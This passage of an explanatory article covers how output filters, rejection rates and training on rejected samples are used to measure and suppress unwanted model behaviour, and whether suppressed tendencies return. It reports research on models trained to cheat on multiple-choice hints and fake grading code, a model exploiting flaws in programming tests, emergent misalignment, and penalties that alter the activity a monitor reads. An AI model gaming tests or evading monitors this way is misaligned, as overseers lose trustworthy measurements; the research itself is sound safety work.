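| Bad answers that the filter misses | Countdown-Code | Still possible, and the missed answers become a larger share |
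| Reasoning that leans towards the bad behaviour | Honest answers to a prompt that encouraged cheating | Usually becomes rarer, but doesn't disappear |
| Patterns with no visible meaning | Number lists from an owl-loving teacher | No push towards the tendency on average |
| The selection of tasks that remain | Possibly the deletion experiment | Still possible |

Reasoning about cheating becomes rarer because the filter rejects a larger share of the answers that contain it. In the earlier example, the model considers cheating in 10% of its ordinary answers and cheats in half of those. The filter therefore removes 5 of every 100 answers, and 5 of the remaining 95, or 5.3%, contain such reasoning. The model learns to consider cheating less often than before, whereas with the encouraging prompt it learned to consider it more than four times as often.

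The average also leaves out some risks. It applies to many samples and a small first step, while real training sets are limited and individual runs can drift. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that even training on an unbiased teacher's data changed how often models showed various traits, and that the size of each change was strongly related to how common the trait was initially. The formula covers only the training prompts, but all prompts share the same weights, so training can worsen answers to other prompts. Africa and Mani's models, for example, became more willing to comply with harmful requests.

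Developers can also depart from the safer case unintentionally. They may add an instruction to get better answers and remove it before training, or show the model the correct solution while it writes its reasoning. They may also train a different version of the model. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, for example, describes training an earlier version on a later version's accepted answers. Cloud and colleagues' theorem applies to models that are closely related but not identical, as these two versions are. If reinforcement learning had given the later version an unwanted habit, the earlier one might have acquired some of it from answers that passed every filter.

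## What do the rejected candidates show, and can they be used for training?

Rejected candidates are direct evidence of what the underlying model would have written without the veto. A developer who keeps them can estimate how strong a tendency is, which prompts bring it out, and whether it differs between model versions. The candidates can also serve as training data, because they are specific examples of what the model should stop writing. Both uses depend on the filter's accuracy.

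### From a rejection rate to a tendency

The rejection rate differs from the rate of bad answers because a filter misses some bad answers and blocks some good ones. Let D be the tendency to give bad answers. Recall is the share of bad answers that the filter catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of good answers that it blocks. Then

rejection rate = D × recall + (1 − D) × false-positive rate

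Solving for D gives

D = (rejection rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. In the earlier example, the filter catches 95% of bad answers, blocks 1% of good ones and rejects 10.4% of candidates. The corrected estimate is (0.104 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.10, which matches the true tendency of 10%.

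The correction is much less reliable for rare behaviour, where most rejections are mistakes. If the same filter rejects 1.1% of candidates, the formula gives a tendency of 0.11%. But if the true false-positive rate is 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimate doubles to 0.21%, and if the rate is 1.1%, the estimate is zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how large the uncertainty can be. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error was that large mostly because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV.

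Retries can also distort the rejection rate. Suppose a perfect filter rejects none of a model's answers to 90 prompts but 90% of its answers to 10 others. The average rejection rate across prompts is 9%. If the system retries until an answer passes, those 10 prompts produce about 100 candidates, of which about 90 are rejected. The other 90 prompts produce one candidate each, so about 47% of all candidates are rejected. Counting only the first attempt at each prompt avoids this.

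### When the filter rejects nothing

If a perfect filter rejects none of N independent samples, the model's tendency to produce bad answers could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. A model with tendency D produces no bad answers in N attempts with probability (1 − D)ᴺ, which drops to 5% when D is about 3/N. So 3,000 samples without a rejection rule out only tendencies above about 0.1%. If the filter catches 95% of bad answers, the limit rises slightly, to about 3/(0.95N).

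A long stretch without rejections can also mean that the filter isn't working. A filter that blocks 1% of good answers should reject about 10 in every 1,000 even if the model never misbehaves, so no rejections in 1,000 would be suspicious.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case of this kind in an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them, such as mishandled order confirmations. A language model that judged the conversations often recorded such problems, and in a set of 220 conversations it noted a suspected bug in 125. But the gate did not use these notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. No correction formula can recover the rate of a defect that never affects the filter's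 output.

### Estimating rarer behaviour

Rare behaviour matters when a model has many users. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) notes that a one-in-a-million event may still happen thousands of times a day.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that checking a single answer per prompt can miss many of the requests a model sometimes answers harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most probable token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

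Importance sampling can reach rare behaviour with fewer samples. Researchers draw answers from a second model, called the proposal, that misbehaves more often, and then correct for the difference. With k samples from a proposal q, the estimate of the original model's tendency is

D ≈ (1/k) Σ B(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

B is 1 for a bad answer and 0 for any other. Suppose the original model gives a particular bad answer once in 10,000 attempts and the proposal gives it once in 10. In 500 samples, the proposal gives it about 50 times. Each has a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. If all 500 samples came directly from the original model, they would probably not include the bad answer at all.

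Angell and colleagues made their proposals by adding a steering vector to the original model's internal activity. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and they could estimate tendencies of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

The method's estimates are right on average, but single estimates can be badly wrong when the proposal's mix of bad answers differs from the original model's. Suppose the original gives two kinds of bad answer, with probabilities of 0.001% and 0.009%, or 0.01% in total. The proposal gives the first kind 10% of the time and the second only 0.01% of the time. About 95% of batches of 500 samples will contain none of the second kind, and the estimate will be about ten times too low. If one appears, its weight is 0.9, and the estimate will be about 18 times too high.

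*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reports errors like these in programming tasks that tested for security flaws. Importance sampling gave an estimate about 77 times too low on one task, where the true failure rate was 0.012%, and 11 times too high on another.

Long answers make the weights less stable because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the original model makes every token 1% more probable than the proposal does, the weight of a 500-token answer is about 145. Yang, Mittal and colleagues also warn in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) that the weights in a sample can look stable even if the proposal almost never produces an important kind of failure. Their method trains the proposal while limiting how far it departs from the original model. On small models, it estimated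 the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion.

EleutherAI, a research group, tried to estimate how often GPT-OSS-20B would exploit flaws in programming tests as it was learning to do so. Early in training, the estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too low. They were based on sampled answers that began with reasoning about exploits, but most of the model's early exploits included no such reasoning and looked accidental. The trend in the estimates predicted which kinds of exploit the model would later use often, but this was an easy test because it mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models that weren't.

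Reichherzer and colleagues offer an alternative for measuring whether fine-tuning made a failure rarer. Let M be the model before fine-tuning and N the model after it. They build a series of models with next-token probabilities proportional to

p_M × (p_M / p_N)^α

Setting α to −1 gives N, and setting it to 0 gives M. Larger values reverse the effect of the fine-tuning and make the failure common enough to measure. The researchers extrapolate back to M and N, assuming the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line. They calculate the slope from the token probabilities of the failures they sampled. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method needs the full token probabilities of both models, and the tests covered only short programs from one 8-billion-parameter model.

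### What the total hides

Two models with the same overall rejection rate can behave very differently, because the rejections may come from only a few prompts. A small change in a prompt's wording can also change how often a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues estimated that Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes 0.02% of the time. When they reworded the question without trying to trick the model, the estimate rose to 45%.

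The kinds of content being rejected can also change while the total rejection rate stays the same. If violent content falls from 8% of answers to 2% while fraud rises from 2% to 8%, the total is still 10%. *DriftGuard* (2026) reports a similar problem in monitoring online comments. A monitor for changes across all comments did not trigger, but one for attacks on people's identities did.

With token masking, software can record m, the total probability of the forbidden tokens, at each position. This is the model's exact tendency to break the rule at that point, so it involves no sampling error. For each answer written under the mask, the software can then multiply the shares that remained:

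(1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂) × (1 − m₃) × …

The average of this product over many masked answers equals the share of answers that would obey the rule with the mask off. This is importance sampling, with the masked model as the proposal. In the earlier example, 90% of masked answers begin with A and have a product of 0.01, while 10% begin with B and have a product of 0.9. The average is 0.099, which matches the 9.9% acceptance rate without the mask.

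A simple average of m would be misleading. An average of 1% over 100 positions could mean that the mask blocks 1% at each position, in which case 37% of answers would pass without the mask. It could also mean that the mask blocks nearly everything at one position, in which case almost none would.

A developer can compare two versions of a model by giving both the same prompts. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of prompts on which the outcome changes, such as from an answer to a refusal. Suppose each version has a rejection on 100 of 1,000 prompts, but only 60 prompts lead to a rejection in both. The total is the same, but the outcome differs on 80 prompts. Some of these differences would appear between two runs of the same version, because models sample at random, so the developer needs a repeat run as a baseline.

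*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes the start of a real past conversation and has the new model write the next response. The Decoder reports that OpenAI tested this on about 1.3 million conversations and finalised its predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at real usage data. According to AlgeriaTech, the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the method could not reliably detect behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

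### When the rejection rate falls

A lower rejection rate may mean that the model has improved or that the filter has stopped detecting the behaviour. Suppose the rate in the main example falls from 10.4% to 3%, and the filter still blocks 1% of good answers. Two explanations fit equally well:

| | Better model | Worse filter |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers the model writes | 2.1% | 10% |
| Bad answers the filter catches | 95% | 21% |
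| Rejection rate | 3% | 3% |
| Bad answers among those released | 0.1% | 8.1% |

The developer can tell whether the filter got worse or the model improved by having people, or an independent classifier, check a random sample of accepted answers. In a sample of 100, they would expect about eight bad answers if the filter had got worse, and probably none if the model had improved.

Running the filter on old examples of bad answers shows only whether it still catches the old model's bad answers. The new model may write bad answers in a form that the filter has never been able to detect. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) therefore recommends testing on newly labelled examples from current traffic. Under its procedure, an updated filter passes only if it catches about as many bad items as before without blocking many more good ones.

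Filters that read a model's internal representations are particularly vulnerable to model updates. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that such classifiers could fail abruptly when the representations shifted by only 1% to 2%, and recommended retraining them for every new model version.

The same filter's error rates can also differ between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a language model judge answers to biology questions. The denominator of the correction formula was about 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen2.5 7B. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the more accurate one look worse, with high apparent confidence. A developer comparing two versions of a model should measure the filter's errors separately on each.

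### Training on pairs

When a system retries after a rejection, it produces a rejected answer and an accepted one to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization can use them as a pair. Let M now be the margin, the quantity in square brackets in the loss given in the first section. It measures how much more the model favours the accepted answer than the reference copy does. Each training step moves the weights in the direction

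β σ(−βM) × [∇log P(y⁺ | x) − ∇log P(y⁻ | x)]

The first gradient raises the probability of the accepted answer, and the second lowers the probability of the rejected one. The factor in front shrinks as the margin grows, so the model learns less from pairs it already separates well.

Preference pairs can teach a model distinctions that imitation does not. In the RESET experiment described earlier, for example, Llama-3-8B almost never reset until the researchers trained it on such pairs.

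However, the loss only compares the two answers, so it can fall even if both become less likely. Suppose each starts with a probability of 10%. If the accepted answer drops to 5% and the rejected one to 0.1%, the loss falls, although 14.9 percentage points have moved to answers outside the pair. Those answers could be better or worse than the rejected one.

### Penalising rejected text directly

A developer can also train on rejected answers without pairing them. One way is to minimize log p, where p is the probability of each token in the rejected answer. Another is to minimize −log(1 − p), known as unlikelihood loss. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version of reinforcement learning that minimizes p itself. The table shows how a step of size 1 changes the logit of a rejected token.

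| Loss | Change in the logit | If p is 0.9 | If p is 0.5 | If p is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log p | −(1 − p) | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.99 |
| −log(1 − p) | −p | −0.90 | −0.50 | −0.01 |
| p | −p(1 − p) | −0.09 | −0.25 | −0.01 |

Minimizing log p pushes hardest when the token is already rare, and the loss has no lower limit, so training can keep changing the model long after the behaviour has almost disappeared. The other two losses have little effect on tokens that are already rare. Zhu and colleagues add that minimizing p also has little effect on tokens the model is nearly certain about, which helps protect ordinary grammar and phrasing that appear in a wrong answer.

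### Reinforcement learning on negative samples alone

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems using only its correct answers, only its incorrect answers, or both. Incorrect answers received a reward of −1. The table shows the share of MATH test problems each model solved at least once in a given number of attempts.

| Answers used in training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
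|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 91.6% | 96.9% |
| Correct only | 74.1% | 86.2% | 91.2% |
| Incorrect only | 75.7% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Both, with correct answers given one tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 92.4% | 96.7% |

Training only on incorrect answers improved single-attempt accuracy slightly more than training only on correct ones, and it did not reduce the range of problems the model could eventually solve. As in the earlier masking example, a reward lowers the logits of all the alternatives, and a penalty raises them. Here, the alternatives include other correct answers.

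With unlimited samples, the two objectives would give the same update. The probabilities of correct and incorrect answers sum to one, so lowering one total raises the other by the same amount. The difference in results must therefore come from practical details, such as the limited number of samples in each batch.

Later results are mixed. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training on incorrect answers alone worked about as well as training on correct ones when the model was already good at the subject, but worse on unfamiliar logic tasks. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that training on only correct or only incorrect answers harmed reasoning as training continued. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work in which models learned considerably more from near misses than from random errors.

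These experiments concern wrong answers to reasoning problems. A penalty for harmful text could work the same way, but the model's other likely outputs may also be harmful.

### Where the probability goes

In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, a penalty raises the logit of every other token v by p × p(v), so the logits of already likely alternatives rise most. Suppose a model chooses among three tokens, two of which lead to bad answers. The table shows the effect of applying one penalty of size 1 to the first bad token.

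| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, penalized | 50% | 39.6% |
| Bad, not penalized | 40% | 49.7% |
| Good | 10% | 10.7% |

Almost all of the probability moves to the other bad token, and the total chance of a bad answer falls only from 90% to 89.3%. If the filter can also detect that token, later penalties will reduce its probability. If it can't, repeated penalties will leave that token with more than 80% of the probability. Ideal accepted-only fine-tuning with the same filter would leave it with exactly 80%, because that method keeps the 4-to-1 ratio between the two remaining tokens.

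A pair that includes a good answer gives the model a specific alternative to learn, but doesn't guarantee that all the probability will shift to that answer. Penalties can also affect the filter's inputs. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, penalties changed the internal activity that the monitor read.

### When the rejection is a mistake

In accepted-only fine-tuning, wrongly rejecting a good answer removes a useful example. With a penalty or a preference pair, the same mistake trains the model to avoid good answers. This becomes more likely as training succeeds. With the filter from the main example, the share of rejected answers that are actually good grows as bad answers become rarer:

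| Bad answers the model writes | Rejected answers that are good |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

Even a correctly rejected answer may contain useful material. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model improved substantially after fine-tuning on reasoning that ended in wrong answers, though it still scored 5–10% below a model trained on correct answers. That reasoning often included useful steps, such as checking earlier work or trying another approach. Penalizing every token in a rejected answer would discourage those steps too.

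*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of mistaken rejections in SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks in which a model's solution earns a reward only if it passes hidden tests. The researchers used two language models to look for tests that rejected correct solutions, and counted an error only if they could reproduce it by running code. In one task, the test required a private function that the problem description never mentioned.

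A test rejected correct solutions in 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. The tasks it never solved had little effect on training, because the training method compares several answers to the same task and all of them had failed. The errors did more harm in the tasks it sometimes solved, where the tests could reward one correct solution and penalize another because of an arbitrary detail.

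Training on audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two benchmarks than training on the same number of original tasks of similar difficulty. Just replacing the tasks the model never solved produced no such gain.

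## Do suppressed tendencies return after further training?

Suppressed tendencies often return after further training, although some methods make the return much slower. A low rate of bad behaviour shows how a model behaves with its current weights, but not how much training would bring the behaviour back. A quick return can be evidence that the model kept the tendency, but only if a model that never had it learns it more slowly.

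### What a low rate leaves open

Suppose a bad answer needs a bad opening and then a continuation in the same vein. Two models can produce equally few bad answers for different reasons:

| | Bad openings | Bad continuations after a bad opening | Bad answers | Bad answers if bad openings rise to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1% | 99% | 1% | 89% |
| Second model | 10% | 10% | 1% | 9% |

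The first model is much easier to spoil, but we could not learn this by counting ordinary answers. Shallow safety training, which mostly changes the first few words of an answer, produces models like this.

In a reactivation test, researchers suppress a behaviour, then measure how often it appears as they train the model further. They may train on examples of the behaviour, which shows how easily someone could bring it back on purpose. They may also train on unrelated tasks, as a company might when it adapts a downloaded model.

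Even training on unrelated data can undo suppression. Doshi and Stickland (*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, 2024) examined two unlearning methods, which are meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and found that such training almost completely restored the models' earlier performance. The format of the new data may matter more than its subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), harmless examples in the same format as the forgotten content brought it back, while examples about the same subjects in a different format did not.

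Superficial features of the data can also mislead researchers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a difference in answer length was the main reason a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models repeatedly became misaligned and recovered.

### Two behaviours to suppress

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues built two model organisms and compared ways of correcting them. The first organism cheats on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contains a hint, such as a remark that an MIT researcher answered E, or fake grading code. The researchers trained it on 2,000 questions, 80% of which had a hint pointing to a wrong option. In the training text, the model notices the hint partway through its reasoning, decides to follow it, and carries on as if it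 were still working out the problem.

Among questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, the exploit rate is the share on which adding the hint changes its answer to the planted one. GPT-OSS-20B already followed some hints before training, which raised its exploit rate from 26.1% to 70.3%.

The second organism has no specific trigger. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Such training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, when a user says they are bored, the model may suggest taking expired medicine. GPT-4o-mini judged 29.5% of the trained model's answers to open questions to be misaligned.

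The main methods they compared were:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good answers. It resembles accepted-only fine-tuning, except that other models wrote the answers.
- Gradient-ascent unlearning lowers the probability of bad examples while training on normal ones to preserve other abilities.
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.
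- Prefix-SFT supplies the beginning of a bad answer and trains the model to imitate a prepared correction.
- PEARL also supplies bad beginnings, but uses reinforcement learning on continuations that the model writes itself.

### How PEARL works

PEARL prepares its bad beginnings before training, by sampling 50 answers to each prompt from the misbehaving model and keeping the bad ones. Each training step then has four parts:

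1. The software cuts off stored bad answers at random points, usually giving two bad beginnings per prompt.
2. The current model writes several continuations of each beginning, and several complete answers from the prompt alone.
3. A scorer rates only the text that the model has just written.
4. The update favours continuations that score better than others from the same starting point.

In the cheating experiment, the correct answer earns +1 and the planted answer −1. The strength of each update depends on the advantage

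A = (r − μ)/σ

where r is the continuation's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose four continuations of a bad beginning earn +1, −1, −1 and −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the one recovery has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58.

If all four answers from the plain prompt earn +1, the standard deviation of their rewards is zero and PEARL discards the group. A model trained with ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from such a group either, but PEARL can still train the model to recover from the bad beginnings.

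### Results before further training

The table gives exploit rates on new questions, along with accuracy when there was no hint.

| Model | Exploit rate, GPT-OSS-20B | Accuracy, GPT-OSS-20B | Exploit rate, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | 57.5% | 19.8% | 53.8% |
| Trained to cheat | 70.3% | 45.5% | 71.9% | 46.8% |
| SFT | 5.9% | 57.2% | 3.9% | 47.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | 56.8% | 0.6% | 39.5% |
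| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 56.8% | 4.7% | 47.0% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 25.1% |
| GRPO after brief SFT | 7.2% | 56.0% | 1.3% | 40.8% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 58.7% | 1.6% | 49.7% |

A low exploit rate can also mean that training has damaged the model. After gradient ascent, Qwen3-4B almost never chose the planted answer, but it answered only 0.7% of the questions with hints correctly. GRPO alone failed on Qwen3-4B because the model's sampled answers were too similar for it to learn much from comparing them. A brief round of SFT fixed this but reduced accuracy somewhat.

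He and colleagues also checked whether the models still reasoned towards the planted answer before giving the correct one. This happened in 33% of the cheating model's correct answers to 30 questions with hints, and in at most 7% after any of the suppression methods.

### Bringing the behaviour back

The researchers then trained the corrected GPT-OSS-20B models on examples of cheating. In a separate test, they trained them on 6,000 ordinary mathematics and programming solutions instead.

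| Method | Exploit rate before | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | Not reported |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL had the lowest exploit rate throughout, but partly because it started lower. After training on 2,000 cheating examples, the odds of cheating had grown about 14-fold for the PEARL model and 9-fold for the SFT model. Ordinary training roughly doubled the exploit rate of the SFT, GRPO and PEARL models.

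On Qwen3-4B, the effect of plain SFT lasted longer than PEARL's. The SFT and PEARL models both had exploit rates of about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the SFT model cheated much less. After ordinary training, the SFT model's exploit rate rose from 3.9% to 4.5%, while the PEARL model's rose from 1.6% to 4.0%. He and colleagues attribute the difference to SFT's training examples, which dealt directly with the hints that triggered the cheating.

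The insecure-code organism had no trigger to target, so the researchers suppressed its behaviour with 500 general safety examples. PEARL's advantage was much larger with this organism. The GRPO and PEARL models in the table also had a brief round of SFT first.

| Method | Misaligned answers before | After 2,000 insecure-code examples | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
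| Prefix-SFT | 1.6% | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

On a wider set of 48 questions, Prefix-SFT started with the lowest rate, 1.2% compared with 1.6% for PEARL. After training on 18,000 insecure-code examples, its rate was 12.5% and PEARL's was 2.0%. A developer who compared only the initial rates would have picked the less durable method.

Prefix-SFT and PEARL used the same bad beginnings, so exposure to them doesn't explain PEARL's durability. Extra sampling doesn't explain it either, because GRPO with as many samples per prompt as PEARL reached 1.5% misalignment after 18,000 examples, compared with 0.12% for PEARL. GPT-4o-mini both provided the training rewards and judged the results, but three other judge models also rated PEARL's answers as the least misaligned.

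Ordinary mathematics and programming examples did not bring this behaviour back. After SFT, they even reduced misalignment, from 3.6% to 0.9%.

Methods that act on a model's internal states have had mixed results. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a pattern of internal activity linked to reckless characters in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Blocking the pattern throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. Editing the weights afterwards left the tendency in place. After one such edit, misalignment reappeared as readily as it did without the edit, and about 97% of the pattern formed again. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a similar restriction during training worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment emerged with further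 passes while the restriction was still active.

### Copying the outputs into a new model

Every method so far leaves the model with most of its old weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues tested whether those weights keep a suppressed ability even when the model's outputs show no sign of it.

They trained one small model on English and Korean and a second, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. They trained a third model to match the oracle in the same way, but started it from random weights.

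When the researchers trained all three models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which progressed at similar speeds. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the suppressed abilities. Two models can therefore give nearly the same outputs and still differ in how quickly they learn an ability.

Accepted-only fine-tuning also usually continues from existing weights, so even a model that learned to match the filtered distribution perfectly might relearn the rejected behaviour faster than a model that had never had it. But Korean and multiplication are abilities, and a tendency to misbehave may not follow the same pattern.

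Developers rarely have an oracle to copy, so the researchers suppressed the unwanted ability with standard unlearning methods, then distilled the resulting model by training a new one to match its output probabilities. In the arithmetic test, one unlearning method reduced accuracy on multiplication and division from about 87% to 1%, and on addition and subtraction from about 88% to 80%. The distilled models relearned the suppressed abilities much more slowly than the models they copied, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted material.

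Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also developed UNDO, which only partly resets the old one:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ is the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise like the starting weights of a new model, and α and β control the size of the reset. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a small amount of noise. The damaged model then learns to match the suppressed model's outputs until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on the abilities worth keeping, or runs out of data.

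A larger α made relearning slower, but repair required more training. At α = 0.6, repair used about 35% of the original training data in the language test and 20% in the arithmetic test. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas perfect filtering requires labels for all of it.

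The method was less successful on Gemma 2 2B, where the researchers tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. Their limited resources allowed them to repair the model with only 0.015% as much data as Google had used to train it. With α = 0.25, the model relearned more slowly, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 55% to 49%. With α = 0.6, the score fell to 25%, no better than guessing.

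These results fit the finding that subliminal learning works mainly between models with the same starting weights. A student with new random weights can copy the suppressed model's visible behaviour, but faint traces of Korean in the outputs would have little effect on it. A student that starts from the old weights already has whatever the suppression left behind. UNDO only partly resets its students' weights, so they fall between these two cases, which may be why larger resets work better. This connection is an inference, because Lee, Foote and colleagues did not test for hidden traits in the outputs.

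### Leaving text out or training against it

Developers can also act before a model learns unwanted material. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared leaving text out of pretraining with both leaving it out and training against it. Leaving text out is like screening out flagged answers, and training against it is like penalizing them.

The researchers trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They used a classifier to rank web documents by medical content and removed the most medical 20% of the text. DETER also applied gradient ascent to the most medical 5% of all the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it took one step that made this text less probable.

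They then trained each model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, and counted how many tokens it needed to predict such text as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered data.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | DETER | DETER relative to filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
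| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

Training against medical text made that text much harder to learn later, especially for the larger models. Performance fell slightly on general text and more on biology, the closest subject. The protection was modest in absolute terms, since every model eventually reached the target and even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data.

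### Stored tendency or easy lesson?

The filtered models caught up after only about 0.1 million tokens, although their pretraining had left out the documents with the most medical content. Someone who knew only how fast they learned might have concluded that their medical knowledge had only been suppressed. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, identify this ambiguity as the main problem with using relearning time as evidence. Without a reliable baseline, a given number of steps could mean that the information was still there or that it was easy to relearn.

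The natural control is a model that never had the behaviour, trained on the same reactivation data. If the suppressed model learns the behaviour faster than this control, it has probably kept something that helps it relearn. If they learn at the same speed, the behaviour's return is no evidence of a stored tendency. If the suppressed model learns more slowly, suppression has made the behaviour harder to learn, which could hide any remnant of the tendency.

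He and colleagues appear to include such a control for the insecure-code behaviour, though they don't discuss it as one. Their results have a row labelled "Base", for a model that started with the same alignment score as the original model. After 2,000 insecure-code examples, 13.3% of its answers were misaligned, and after 18,000, 26.5% were. The organism suppressed with SFT reached only 7.2% and 14.8%. So the model with no history of misalignment became misaligned faster than the one that had been misaligned before.

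So the return of misalignment after SFT is not good evidence of a stored tendency. But the suppressed model had also received safety training that the original had not, and this could have masked any tendency that remained. A fairer control would give the original model the same safety training before training it on the insecure code, but the researchers did not run one. They report no reactivation control for the cheating behaviour.

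The Korean experiment has a closer control, an oracle that had never read Korean. The formerly bilingual model matched the oracle's outputs before relearning began, so the difference in how fast the two learned Korean is good evidence that the old weights still held something useful.

Other controlled experiments also found that traces remained:

- In *Lost but not erased* (2026), a speech model that had lost German relearned it faster than models that had never heard German. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced its earliest layers, which suggests that the model had kept knowledge of the sounds.
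- *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compared unlearned models with models retrained without the forgotten data. After training on five of the forgotten examples, models from two of the unlearning methods recovered sooner than the retrained ones.
- *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) found that a model relearned old associations faster than comparable new ones. Associations for which it had earlier learned a wrong answer showed no advantage, so practice with the same question did not explain the result.

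Deeb and Roger divide the forgotten facts into two groups, retrain the model on one, and test it on the other, rather than measuring how fast it relearns. The facts are independent, such as the years of unrelated historical events, so learning the first group barely helps the model guess the second. Any large improvement on the second group must come from information that was still in the weights.

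For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, retraining on one group restored at least 88% of the original accuracy on the other. In the same test on made-up birthdays that the model had never learned, its accuracy reached at most 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) used a similar design with a smaller Llama model. In the worst case, retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts raised accuracy on the rest from 0% to over 60%.

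Facts that a model learned in fine-tuning were easier to remove. When Deeb and Roger taught the model the birthdays and then made it forget them, two of the three unlearning methods kept recovery below 35%. Model organisms also acquire their behaviour through fine-tuning, so tests on them may overestimate how well suppression works on a tendency from pretraining.

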